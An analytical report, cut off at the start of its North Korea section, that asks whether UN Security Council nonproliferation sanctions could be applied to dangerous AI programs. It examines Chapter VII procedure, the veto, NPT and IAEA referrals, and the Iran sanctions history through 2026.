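# Whether UN nonproliferation sanctions could be applied to dangerous AI programs

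## How the Security Council sanctions weapons programs, and why AI may not fit

The United Nations Security Council is a body of fifteen states with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can order every UN member to stop selling a country certain goods, freeze its officials' money, or cut off trade with it altogether. Since 2006 it has used that power against the nuclear and missile programs of Iran and North Korea.

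As AI systems have grown more capable, people who work on AI governance have asked whether the Council could also sanction an AI program that other states consider dangerous. One answer is that it could not, because no treaty defines a forbidden AI program, whereas Iran and North Korea had joined a treaty that defined their offense. Those two countries also had no veto, while the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are mostly in the United States and China, two of the five states that can defeat a resolution by voting against it. This answer is probably right in part, but it combines several claims, and separating them requires knowing how the Council moves from concern about a program to sanctions.

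### From a threat to a binding order

The Security Council's power to impose sanctions comes from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter of 1945. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, considered whether the Council had lawfully created the tribunal. The judges called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than aggression is. They said the Council must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles, but they left it broad discretion. The UN's survey of Council practice, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, lists civil conflicts among the situations that have qualified, along with generic dangers such as terrorism,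 the spread of weapons of mass destruction and trafficking in small arms.

Before it imposes penalties, the Council may use Article 40 to call for provisional steps that keep a situation from getting worse, usually a ceasefire or a withdrawal of troops. Lawyers disagree about whether such a call is legally binding, and the ICTY judges thought the question very controversial. Wood and Sthoeger (2022), in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, think the Council's record largely settles that it can be. The Council "ordered" a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40 in 1948, and in 2006 it invoked the article to make Iran's suspension of nuclear work mandatory. The dispute has little practical effect, because the Council could issue the same order under Article 41. A provisional demand is mainly useful politically, because a government's defiance gives members that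 were reluctant to act against it a new reason to do so.

The Council imposes sanctions under Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force. The article lists examples, including interrupting trade, rail, sea and air links, and "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Wood and Sthoeger read the list as open-ended, and the Council has treated it that way, adding travel bans, financial restrictions and even criminal tribunals. The Council would need no new authority to embargo AI chips or the rental of computing power.

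Article 25 makes these measures legally binding on every UN member, including states with no stake in the dispute, because members agree in it to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. The target cannot object that its program is an internal affair, because Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of domestic matters, makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

Which parts of a Security Council resolution are binding depends on the verbs used. Mutalov (2025), in *UN Security Council’s Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*, explains that diplomats read "decides" and "demands" as creating obligations, but ordinarily don't read "urges", "recommends" and "calls upon" that way. The United States is stricter than some other countries and treats only "decides" or an equivalent as binding.

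### Nine votes and no veto

A sanctions resolution passes if nine of the fifteen members vote for it and no permanent member votes against. The permanent members, or P5, are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains, even though the wording of Article 27(3), "concurring votes", sounds as if all five must vote yes. The Council's Syrian president described this as established practice in 1947, and nobody objected. The International Court of Justice relied on the same practice in 1971, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on Council procedure. A P5 ally can therefore block sanctions on a target only if it is willing to vote no publicly.

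Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but this rule does not cover sanctions. It applies to decisions under Chapter VI, where the Council recommends ways to settle disputes peacefully, and under Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. Sanctions fall under Chapter VII, where Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) confirms that permanent members keep their veto. The United States or China could therefore block a sanctions resolution about a laboratory in its own country.

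The abstention rule has fallen out of use even where it applies. Argentina was the last state to abstain under it, in the June 1960 vote on the Eichmann affair. When Russia vetoed a Chapter VI draft on Ukraine in 2014, the Council did not discuss the rule. Because the rule does not apply to sanctions, the United States or China could veto sanctions against itself without breaking the Charter.

### What the nuclear treaty adds

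The Security Council can impose these sanctions without a weapons treaty, but the nuclear cases involved one, the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT). Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it builds a bomb later.

Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give their weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. The remaining parties promise in Article II not to receive, make or acquire such weapons. In Article III they also accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their nuclear material. Article IV preserves every party's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty therefore bans using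 nuclear technology for weapons, and a government can have a uranium enrichment plant and still comply. The inspections are meant to distinguish power programs from weapons programs, which can look much alike from outside.

The treaty has no clause on what happens to a party that cheats. It mentions the Security Council only once, in Article X, which requires a state that wants to leave to give the Council and the other parties three months' notice and describe the "extraordinary events" behind its decision.

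The IAEA Statute sets out how a case reaches the Security Council. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the violation and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Diplomats call this report a referral. The Statute uses "shall" for each step, so the procedure is automatic in theory, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out.

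In practice the Board has to find, by majority vote, that non-compliance occurred. Mutalov recounts that in February 1993 the Board deliberately kept the word "non-compliance" out of a resolution on North Korea because using it would have triggered the duty to report. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*), but the referral took a separate resolution (The Express Tribune, 2026), which came fifteen months later. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, counted only six states referred in the agency's history: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

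Carlson's paper is most useful on the question of proof. Inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb, so the model safeguards agreement allows the Board to report a state when the agency cannot confirm that all the material under safeguards has stayed out of weapons. The Board must still weigh the facts and hear the state's explanation, but it can report a government to the Council for refusing to cooperate. It can do so only because that government agreed beforehand to let inspectors in. A state that never agreed to inspections breaks no safeguards agreement by refusing them. Carlson also found that "diversion" and "non-compliance" still had no accepted definitions fifty years after the IAEA settled the model agreement, so a rule on AI could be fairly vague and still be no worse than the nuclear one.

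Mutalov also notes that the five states the NPT permits to have nuclear weapons are the same five that hold vetoes on the Security Council. Any forbidden nuclear program they vote to punish therefore belongs to another state, so enforcing the rule never threatens them. Article VI does commit every party, including these five, to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, but the treaty provides no inspectors to check whether they do.

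Other parties resent this. In 2026 the review conference for the treaty, which has 191 parties, failed for the third time in a row to agree on an outcome. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) quotes Iran's delegate calling the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to give up their arsenals a "manifest violation". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force.

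### The argument about AI

The case against AI sanctions can be stated more precisely with two terms. A *treaty baseline* is a rule, accepted before the dispute, that defines which programs are forbidden and to whom. An *outlier target* is a state that is not a permanent member of the Security Council and that no permanent member will protect with a veto.

1. The Security Council imposes binding sanctions on a weapons program only if there is a treaty baseline and the program belongs to an outlier target.
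2. There is no treaty baseline for AI.
3. The leading AI programs are in the United States and China, which are permanent members and so not outlier targets.
4. Therefore the Council will not impose binding sanctions on the leading AI programs.

The argument is valid, and premise 1 needs only one of the other two premises to reach the conclusion, though those two differ in how many programs they put beyond the Council's reach. If the Council cannot act without a treaty baseline, it cannot sanction any AI program in the world, including one in a small country with no allies. The veto protects far fewer programs, namely those of the P5 and of states that a P5 member will shield. Someone who accepts the point about vetoes but doubts the point about treaties should expect the Council to be powerless over the most advanced developers but able to sanction a reckless latecomer.

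The argument depends mostly on Premise 1, which the two famous cases, Iran and North Korea, support less than they seem to. Both countries had joined the NPT, and neither had a protector willing to veto the sanctions when they began, so these cases cannot show which condition mattered. Telling the two apart would require cases where a country had joined a treaty but had a protector, or had neither a treaty nor a protector.

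As a statement of law, the "only if" claim is wrong about treaties, because Article 39 requires a threat to the peace, and a state can threaten the peace without breaking a treaty. The Council also doesn't need a referral from an inspectorate, since Article 35 allows any UN member to bring a dangerous situation to it. The Council has not always spelled out even the finding that the Charter does require. Wood and Sthoeger note that its first two resolutions on Iran's program, both from 2006, contain no explicit determination of a threat to the peace. The earlier one refers to concern about "proliferation risks". Wood and Sthoeger think the finding may have been implicit, and that the Council ought to make one before using Chapter VII. An opinion article in The National (2026) described this kind of latitude as a sign of decay, in which Article 39 works "less as a legal standard than as a voting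 outcome". That complaint may well be fair, but it gives no reason to expect that the lack of an AI treaty would keep the Council from acting.

The more plausible version of the argument is political. When a state has broken its own promise, other governments can vote to punish it without appearing to invent an offense. They also run less risk of setting a precedent that could be used against them. China might allow a resolution that enforces an agreement the state had already made, but veto the same sanctions if they rested only on the Council's concern. This is a claim about how governments behave, so only the record of cases can test it.

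In practice, a sanctions resolution also has to identify the activity that must stop and the goods that customs officers should hold at the border. Someone has to be able to tell when the activity has stopped, or it will be unclear when to lift the sanctions. For nuclear programs, the Council could rely on the NPT and the IAEA for much of this. For AI, it could in principle write the definitions itself and appoint its own inspectors, but it would be starting from nothing during a crisis.

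Several proposals for AI take the IAEA as a model. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies the agency for lessons and explains that it cannot punish anyone. The agency supplies information, while the Security Council holds the power to impose sanctions. The paper leaves the question of how to respond to a confirmed violation of an AI agreement for future work. An IAEA for AI might solve the problems of definition and proof, but the Council's permanent members could still veto sanctions.

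### Who counts as an outlier

The claim that the Council sanctions outliers, meaning states that nobody would protect, is circular if the only evidence that nobody would protect a state is that nobody did. No case could then count against the claim. The evidence of protection has to come from outside the Council's vote on the sanctions, and preferably from before it. It could be a defense pact, a record of vetoes on the state's behalf, or a vote in another body. Trade is weaker evidence, since governments sometimes vote to punish major trading partners.

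For example, in September 2026 the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and on the same day they joined Iran in a statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). They could not block the referral because no state has a veto on the Board, but they can veto sanctions in the Council. For that reason, both the Arms Control Association and the Associated Press, in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), thought new sanctions unlikely. An observer could have classed Iran as protected on the day of the Board vote, before the Council met.

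Yet the IAEA Board had also referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and that time a series of sanctions resolutions followed. Evidently, a country's isolation can end within twenty years. A country with no patron on the Council now may have one by the time its data centers cause alarm.

### Three tests of success

People who say that sanctions "worked" or "failed" may be talking about what the Security Council decided, how national governments enforced it, or what happened in the target's laboratories. Three tests distinguish these.

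The *adoption* stage covers whether the Council took a binding decision. That depends on the verbs the Council used and on whether it passed a resolution or issued a statement of concern. The veto applies only at this stage.

*Implementation* refers to whether states carry out the Council's decision. The Council has no customs service, so each member has to put the sanctions into effect at the national level and report back to the UN, as Wasil and colleagues note. A permanent member that let a resolution pass can still enforce it halfheartedly, which does it less diplomatic harm than a veto and is much less visible.

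*Effect* means whether the program changed, and judging it depends partly on what the sanctions were for. According to Mutalov, the first sanctions on North Korea were meant to reverse its policies, constrain its capabilities, signal support for the norm against proliferation and help negotiations along. If a program keeps growing, but more slowly and at greater expense, the sanctions have failed to reverse it but have had partial success in constraining it. A signal to third countries may be worth sending, but it is not an effect on the program.

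It is also hard to tell whether sanctions caused a program to shrink, because a bargain, a change of government or an air raid can have the same effect, and several of these often happen together. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the IAEA still could not verify the status of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium. Without that information, nobody can say with much confidence how much the program has changed, let alone how much of the change is due to sanctions.

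## Iran: sanctions built on a treaty breach, and disputed since 2025

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970, and its safeguards agreement requires it to tell the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where it processes and stores the material. In August 2002 an exile group announced that Iran was building two undeclared nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors began checking Iran's account of its past nuclear work, and in November 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material, what it had done with it, and the facilities involved.

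The IAEA's Board of Governors took almost two more years to call this non-compliance. During that time, Britain, France and Germany (the E3) tried to persuade Iran to give up enriching uranium. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can produce reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. Iran voluntarily suspended enrichment in November 2003 and agreed to a more detailed suspension a year later. Reed (2006), in *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, dates the breach of that agreement to 10 August 2005, when Iran removed IAEA seals from a plant at Esfahan that prepares uranium for enrichment.

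On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Iran Watch's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) lists 22 votes in favor, one against (Venezuela) and twelve abstentions, including Russia and China. In its resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the Board relied on ElBaradei's report from 2003 and acknowledged that Iran had since made "good progress" in correcting its breaches. The Board therefore condemned conduct it had known about for two years, and did so six weeks after Iran restarted work that the treaty permits. Iran's concealment gave other governments legal grounds to act, but the timing suggests that they acted because they were worried about enrichment.

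The Board left the referral for later. In an interview with Iranian state television that the IAEA published, ElBaradei said the timing would depend largely on the negotiations. When Iran resumed centrifuge research in January 2006, the E3 called for a special meeting. On 4 February, the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted no. Iran Watch's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2006) shows that Russia and China moved from abstaining to voting yes.

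The United States and the Europeans backed a Russian offer to enrich Iran's uranium at a jointly owned plant on Russian soil, largely to win Russian and Chinese support for a referral, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Winning that support also took an agreement among the six governments, on 30 January, that the Council would wait until after the Board's March meeting before acting. Even with a formal finding of breach, the permanent members needed months of bargaining to agree on sending a report to the Council.

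### From a demand to four rounds of sanctions

The Council began with a statement by its president in March 2006. In its first resolution, Resolution 1696 of 31 July, it demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel) within one month. The United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006) reproduces the text, in which the Council invoked Article 40 of the Charter "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". Qatar cast the only vote against. It supported the aim but objected to the timing, because its region was "inflamed" and Iran had asked for more time to answer an offer from the six governments.

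Iran did not suspend the work, and on 23 December the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737, this time under Article 41. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) sets out the terms. Every state had to stop supplying Iran with listed goods that could help its enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water or missile work, and to refuse related training and finance. States also had to freeze the assets of people and organizations that the Council named. The Council promised to suspend these measures for as long as Iran suspended the nuclear work, and to end them if Iran complied in full. The Council later imposed three more rounds of sanctions.

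| Date | Resolution | In favor | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2006 | 1696: demand to suspend enrichment | 14 | Qatar | none |
| 23 December 2006 | 1737: nuclear trade ban, asset freezes | 15 | none | none |
| 24 March 2007 | 1747: ban on Iranian arms exports, more asset freezes | 15 | none | none |
| 3 March 2008 | 1803: cargo inspections, vigilance over banks | 14 | none | Indonesia |
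| 9 June 2010 | 1929: broader military and financial sanctions | 12 | Brazil, Turkey | Lebanon |

Security Council support for the sanctions shrank slightly over time. Indonesia abstained in 2008, as NU Online reported, and Brazil and Turkey voted no in 2010, according to energia.gr's *UN hits Iran with new sanctions over nuclear program*. But all five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voted for every one of these resolutions.

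Russia and China explained their votes largely by pointing to the IAEA. In July 2006, China's representative said the Council's role was to protect the non-proliferation system and strengthen the agency's authority, and Russia's representative called support for the agency the resolution's main purpose. In December, the Russian representative added that the restrictions had to match the areas that concerned the agency and should not affect other cooperation with Iran. Resolution 1737 accordingly exempts equipment for light-water reactors, one of which Russia was building for Iran at Bushehr. Russia could thus use the agency's findings as a publicly defensible reason to vote for sanctions and as a basis for limiting them.

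The treaty system also spared the Council much of the drafting. Resolution 1737 defined most of the forbidden nuclear trade by citing lists that nuclear exporters already used for licensing. IAEA inspectors, already in the country, had to report within 60 days whether Iran had stopped.

### Banning what the treaty allows

However, the Council went further than the treaty, which allows enrichment under inspection. In July 2006, Iran's representative told the Council that his country was facing punishment for using its "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology at safeguarded plants. He complained that states that had stayed outside the treaty were getting nuclear cooperation agreements.

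Iran was correct on the narrow legal point, as Reed accepts. Neither the NPT nor the IAEA Statute lets the agency order a state to stop enriching uranium. The Board itself had described Iran's suspension of enrichment as voluntary and not legally binding in its 2005 resolution. The Council turned the agency's request into an obligation a year later, when it wrote of the suspension "required by the IAEA".

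Reed answers that the Council can create obligations that the IAEA cannot. The Charter makes the Council's decisions binding, and Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those under any other agreement. If the Council orders a state to stop doing something that a treaty allows, the state has to stop. This seems right, but Reed also argues that the Council determined the existence of a threat to the peace simply by adopting resolution 1696. That argument is weaker, because the resolution contains no explicit finding of such a threat.

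Another reply to Iran relies on the wording of Article IV, which protects peaceful nuclear work "in conformity with Articles I and II". A state trying to build a bomb would be breaking Article II and could hardly claim that right. But the Board never found that Iran had broken Article II. Its 2005 finding concerned safeguards, and it said it was "uncertain of Iran's motives" for the concealment.

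Iran had therefore broken its duty to declare its material, and the Council responded by forbidding other activities. It ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and to halt a heavy-water research reactor that the Board had only asked Iran to reconsider. In this best-known case, the Council wrote much of the prohibition itself, which weakens the claim that it needs a treaty to define which programs are forbidden. The treaty did, however, give it a proven offense to start from. The Council "decides" that Iran must suspend enrichment, but it only "calls upon" Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access and that states are free to refuse.

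### The 2015 deal and the reversed veto

For years the sanctions did not achieve what the Council had demanded. In February 2006, according to the Arms Control Association, Iran was feeding uranium gas into a chain of ten centrifuges. By 2015 it had thousands. In July of that year, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to shrink the program under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). It accepted close monitoring, a 3.67 percent limit on enrichment and a cap on its stockpile in exchange for an end to the UN sanctions.

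It is hard to say how much of this the Council's measures achieved. The United States and the European Union had added their own oil and banking sanctions, which did far more damage to Iran's economy. The states negotiating with Iran also made a large concession by letting it keep enriching uranium, which the Council had been ordering it to stop for nine years. The UN sanctions probably helped bring about a deal that constrained the program, but they did not force Iran to obey resolution 1696.

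The Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 and ended its earlier resolutions on Iran, with a provision for bringing them back. Under ordinary rules, if Iran cheated, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore the sanctions. The negotiators avoided this by changing the question on which the Council would vote. Mishra, in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, explains the procedure, known as snapback:

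1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would *continue* the sanctions relief.
3. If that resolution does not pass, the old sanctions return automatically.

Sedehi calls this a reverse veto in *UN Sanctions on Iran*. Any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the resolution that would keep them lifted, while a member that wants to protect Iran has no resolution to veto. By voting for this arrangement in 2015, Russia and China gave up their power to block the return of these sanctions. Unless a state used snapback first, resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October 2025, and the whole sanctions system would end with it.

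The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. About a year later, Iran started to exceed the agreed limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, a short step from the weapons-grade level of roughly 90 percent. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes that this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, by an IAEA measure.

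### The votes of September 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in response. On 28 August the E3 notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, dealt with its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran signed an arrangement with the agency in Cairo on 9 September. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, reports that the Europeans thought it inadequate because it set no timetable for visits to the bombed sites.

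On 19 September the Council voted down a draft to continue the relief, which South Korea had put forward as that month's president. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months to leave time for diplomacy. Their draft failed by the same count, 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

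The draft of 19 September fell so far short of the nine votes it needed that the three Western permanent members did not have to use their vetoes. Snapback still decided the outcome. If the E3 had instead proposed new sanctions, the nine members who opposed the relief would have been enough to pass them, but Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution and kept Iran free of UN sanctions.

The UN Secretariat considers that the old sanctions came back into force on the evening of 27 September, New York time. Russia, China and Iran say they never did. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," the Russian representative told the Council on 26 September. The three countries hold that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October, as planned, and that the UN sanctions on Iran ended for good.

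The three governments' main legal objection is that the E3 notified the Council without first completing the deal's dispute process. Under paragraph 36 of the deal, a complaint goes first to a Joint Commission of the participants, which has 15 days, and then to their foreign ministers for another 15. If that fails, the complaining state can ask an advisory board for a non-binding opinion, which the Joint Commission then considers. The three governments argue that only a complaint still unresolved after this process can be the basis for notifying the Council. Since the deal is an annex to resolution 2231, they read the two together and conclude that the E3's letter was not a valid notification and that the vote of 19 September therefore had no legal effect.

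The British representative answered that, under paragraph 11 of the resolution, a participant need only give notification of an issue that it "believes constitutes" significant non-performance. Sedehi reports facts that support each side. The E3 started the dispute process in 2020, but the Joint Commission never convened and the later stages did not take place. The E3 had also made the same argument against Iran, saying that Iran could not cut back its commitments without first exhausting the process.

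The E3 have the stronger argument on the wording of paragraph 11, which makes the notifying state's own belief the test. The objection isn't frivolous, though, because the participants presumably wrote paragraph 36 so that disputes would go through its process before reaching the Security Council.

Iran and its supporters add that the E3 had themselves broken the deal by going along with American sanctions and failing to deliver the trade Iran was promised. They argue that a state in breach of an agreement cannot invoke it against others, a principle lawyers call the clean hands doctrine. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to treat the doctrine as a reason to reject a case at the outset, and thinks the three governments would do better to appeal to reciprocity and good faith. Iran also accuses the E3 of bad faith for pressing on after the Cairo arrangement.

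The Council could settle whether the sanctions are in force by adopting a resolution, but all five permanent members would have to consent, and they disagree.

### A sanctions committee that needs everyone's consent

After the Council adopts sanctions, someone has to add names to the list of frozen accounts, consider exemption requests and investigate violations. For Iran, a committee created by resolution 1737 does this work, and all fifteen Council members sit on it. According to Sedehi, a proposal circulated by the chair passes if nobody objects within ten days, and the committee needs consensus even to adopt a meeting agenda.

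The permanent members' veto formally covers only votes in the Council, but a single objection in the committee has the same effect. Elected members leave after two years, while Russia and China can object indefinitely. They can therefore stop the committee from enforcing the sanctions, even though they could not stop the sanctions from returning. A panel of experts used to investigate evasion for the committee, but the Council let the panel's mandate lapse after the 2015 deal. Russia or China could block a decision to revive the panel, and Russia has promised to resist it.

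Resolution 1737 requires the committee to report to the Council at least every 90 days. In June 2026 Colombia, the Council's president and the committee's acting chair, prepared a report that the American representative called "entirely factual", but two members blocked it. According to the meeting record in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), Russia then asked for a vote on whether the Council should meet about the committee, arguing that the committee had ceased to exist in 2015.

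Russia lost that vote on 9 June by 11 to 2. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that China also voted no, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, so nine votes were enough to hold the meeting. But the meeting could only discuss the committee's paralysis. Liberia proposed that the Secretariat temporarily take over the reporting, and the representative of the Democratic Republic of the Congo doubted that the existing stopgap could work for long.

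The dispute has also affected sanctions unrelated to Iran. At the same meeting, Russia complained that European members were delaying the yearly distribution of committee chairs by insisting that it include the 1737 Committee. For the Europeans, leaving the committee out would mean conceding that it no longer exists.

The restored sanctions are therefore hard to classify. The Council adopted them between 2006 and 2010, and a procedure its members agreed to in 2015 brought them back. Governments that want to restrict trade with Iran can cite them as binding law, while those that don't can cite the Russian and Chinese position, and the committee will not act against them. Sedehi expects many states to do the latter.

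The sanctions' effect on Iran's nuclear program is even harder to judge. Iran first responded to their return by saying it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, so they may have made inspections less likely. Iran has also been at war with the United States and Israel since early 2026, and any change in its program may be due more to bombing than to trade restrictions.

### Two referrals, twenty years apart

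On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the second time. The Board based this decision on a finding of non-compliance that it made on 12 June 2025, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026, but the Board's own documents support Reuters. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board "finds" that Iran's failures constitute non-compliance. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026), it only "recalls" that finding and regrets that Iran has not remedied the problem.

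After the referral, Iran's foreign ministry denied that Iran had been in non-compliance and said the supposed violations came from the American and Israeli attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). But the attacks cannot account for the Board's finding, because the Board made it the day before Israel started bombing. The finding concerned nuclear material and activities that Iran had not declared at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and for which it had given no credible explanation since 2019.

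They are more relevant to the newer complaint that Iran keeps inspectors away from its bombed plants and will not account for its enriched uranium. Iran says that inspections are impossible during the war. Fighting around the week of the referral made this somewhat more plausible, since the United States had just destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran had struck back at American targets in Jordan (Associated Press, 2026). The E3 and the United States replied, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the agency itself saw no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out.

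The Board made its first referral in February 2006, four and a half months after its September 2005 finding. It took fifteen months after its later finding to make the second. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Western sponsors list five occasions when the Board put off its duty to report, each time to give Iran a chance to cooperate.

The Board's two votes to refer Iran had similar totals, but different countries voted against. The first referral passed 27 to 3 with five abstentions in 2006, opposed by Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. The second passed 23 to 3 with eight abstentions in 2026, opposed by Russia, China and Niger. Support had been growing before the second referral. The finding of non-compliance in June 2025 got 19 votes, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), and the resolution of June 2026 got 21.

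Both times, the Board applied the same article of its Statute to the same safeguards agreement, under a treaty to which Iran still belonged. The second case was, if anything, stronger, because Iran had far more enriched uranium and inspectors could see less of it. The 2006 referral led to sanctions within eleven months, but hardly anyone expected the 2026 referral to lead to any, because two permanent members now opposed them.

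A treaty baseline is therefore not sufficient for sanctions. With inspectors and a rule that most governments accept, a case can reach the Security Council, since no state has a veto on the IAEA Board. Whether the Council then imposes sanctions depends on its permanent members. An AI treaty with its own inspectorate would presumably face the same limit. The Iranian case can't show whether a baseline is *necessary*, because Iran had accepted one throughout.

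The Iran case suggests that agreement on a rule can weaken over time. In 2006 Russia and China could join the West in treating the IAEA's findings as a reason to act. By 2025 China was blaming the crisis on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal, and both governments described the E3 (Britain, France and Germany) as violators who had no standing to complain. Russia and China have other motives for siding with Iran, so the legal argument doesn't fully explain their position. Still, the American withdrawal and the bombing of plants under safeguards made it easier for them to present enforcement of the treaty as a Western campaign.

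Russia and China do not protect Iran from every Council action. In 2026 they abstained on resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on Jordan and six Gulf states and called them a serious threat to international peace and security. It passed 13 to 0, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution on Iran and Gulf States* (2026). Russia and China let through this condemnation of Iran's missile and drone attacks while refusing to accept sanctions on its nuclear work, so whether a state counts as an outlier target may depend on what the Council wants to do to it.

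### The dispute reaches the treaty itself

The division over Iran also helped prevent agreement at the NPT review conference of May 2026, which worked by consensus. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) trace much of the deadlock to the statement in paragraph 15 of the final draft that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on keeping the statement. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document forward because there was no consensus.

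Article II of the treaty already forbids Iran, like every other non-nuclear-weapon state, to acquire nuclear weapons. But the sentence the United States wanted named only Iran, and the word "never" arguably went beyond the treaty, which binds its parties only as long as they stay in it.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the failure, but says the conference would probably have failed anyway. Russia wanted to delete a passage on North Korea, and the parties could not agree on what to say about the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian forces occupy. The five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to weaken the language on disarmament. When Viet tried to salvage at least a procedural agreement on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

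Politicians in Iran are now debating whether to stay in the treaty. In December 2006, on the day the Council first imposed sanctions, Iran's representative said the country was ready to guarantee that it would never withdraw. President Masoud Pezeshkian still ruled out leaving in September 2025, when the sanctions were about to return. By 13 November 2026, members of parliament were debating both withdrawal and a change in the country's nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Iran remains bound by the ban on nuclear weapons and the duty to accept inspections until it gives notice under Article X and the notice period ends.

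## North Korea: sanctions on a state that left the treaty

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, a step that Iranian politicians are debating. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. North Korea is therefore a better test than Iran of whether the Council will punish a state that is no longer bound by the treaty, though governments and lawyers never agreed on whether North Korea had really left.

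### The first referral

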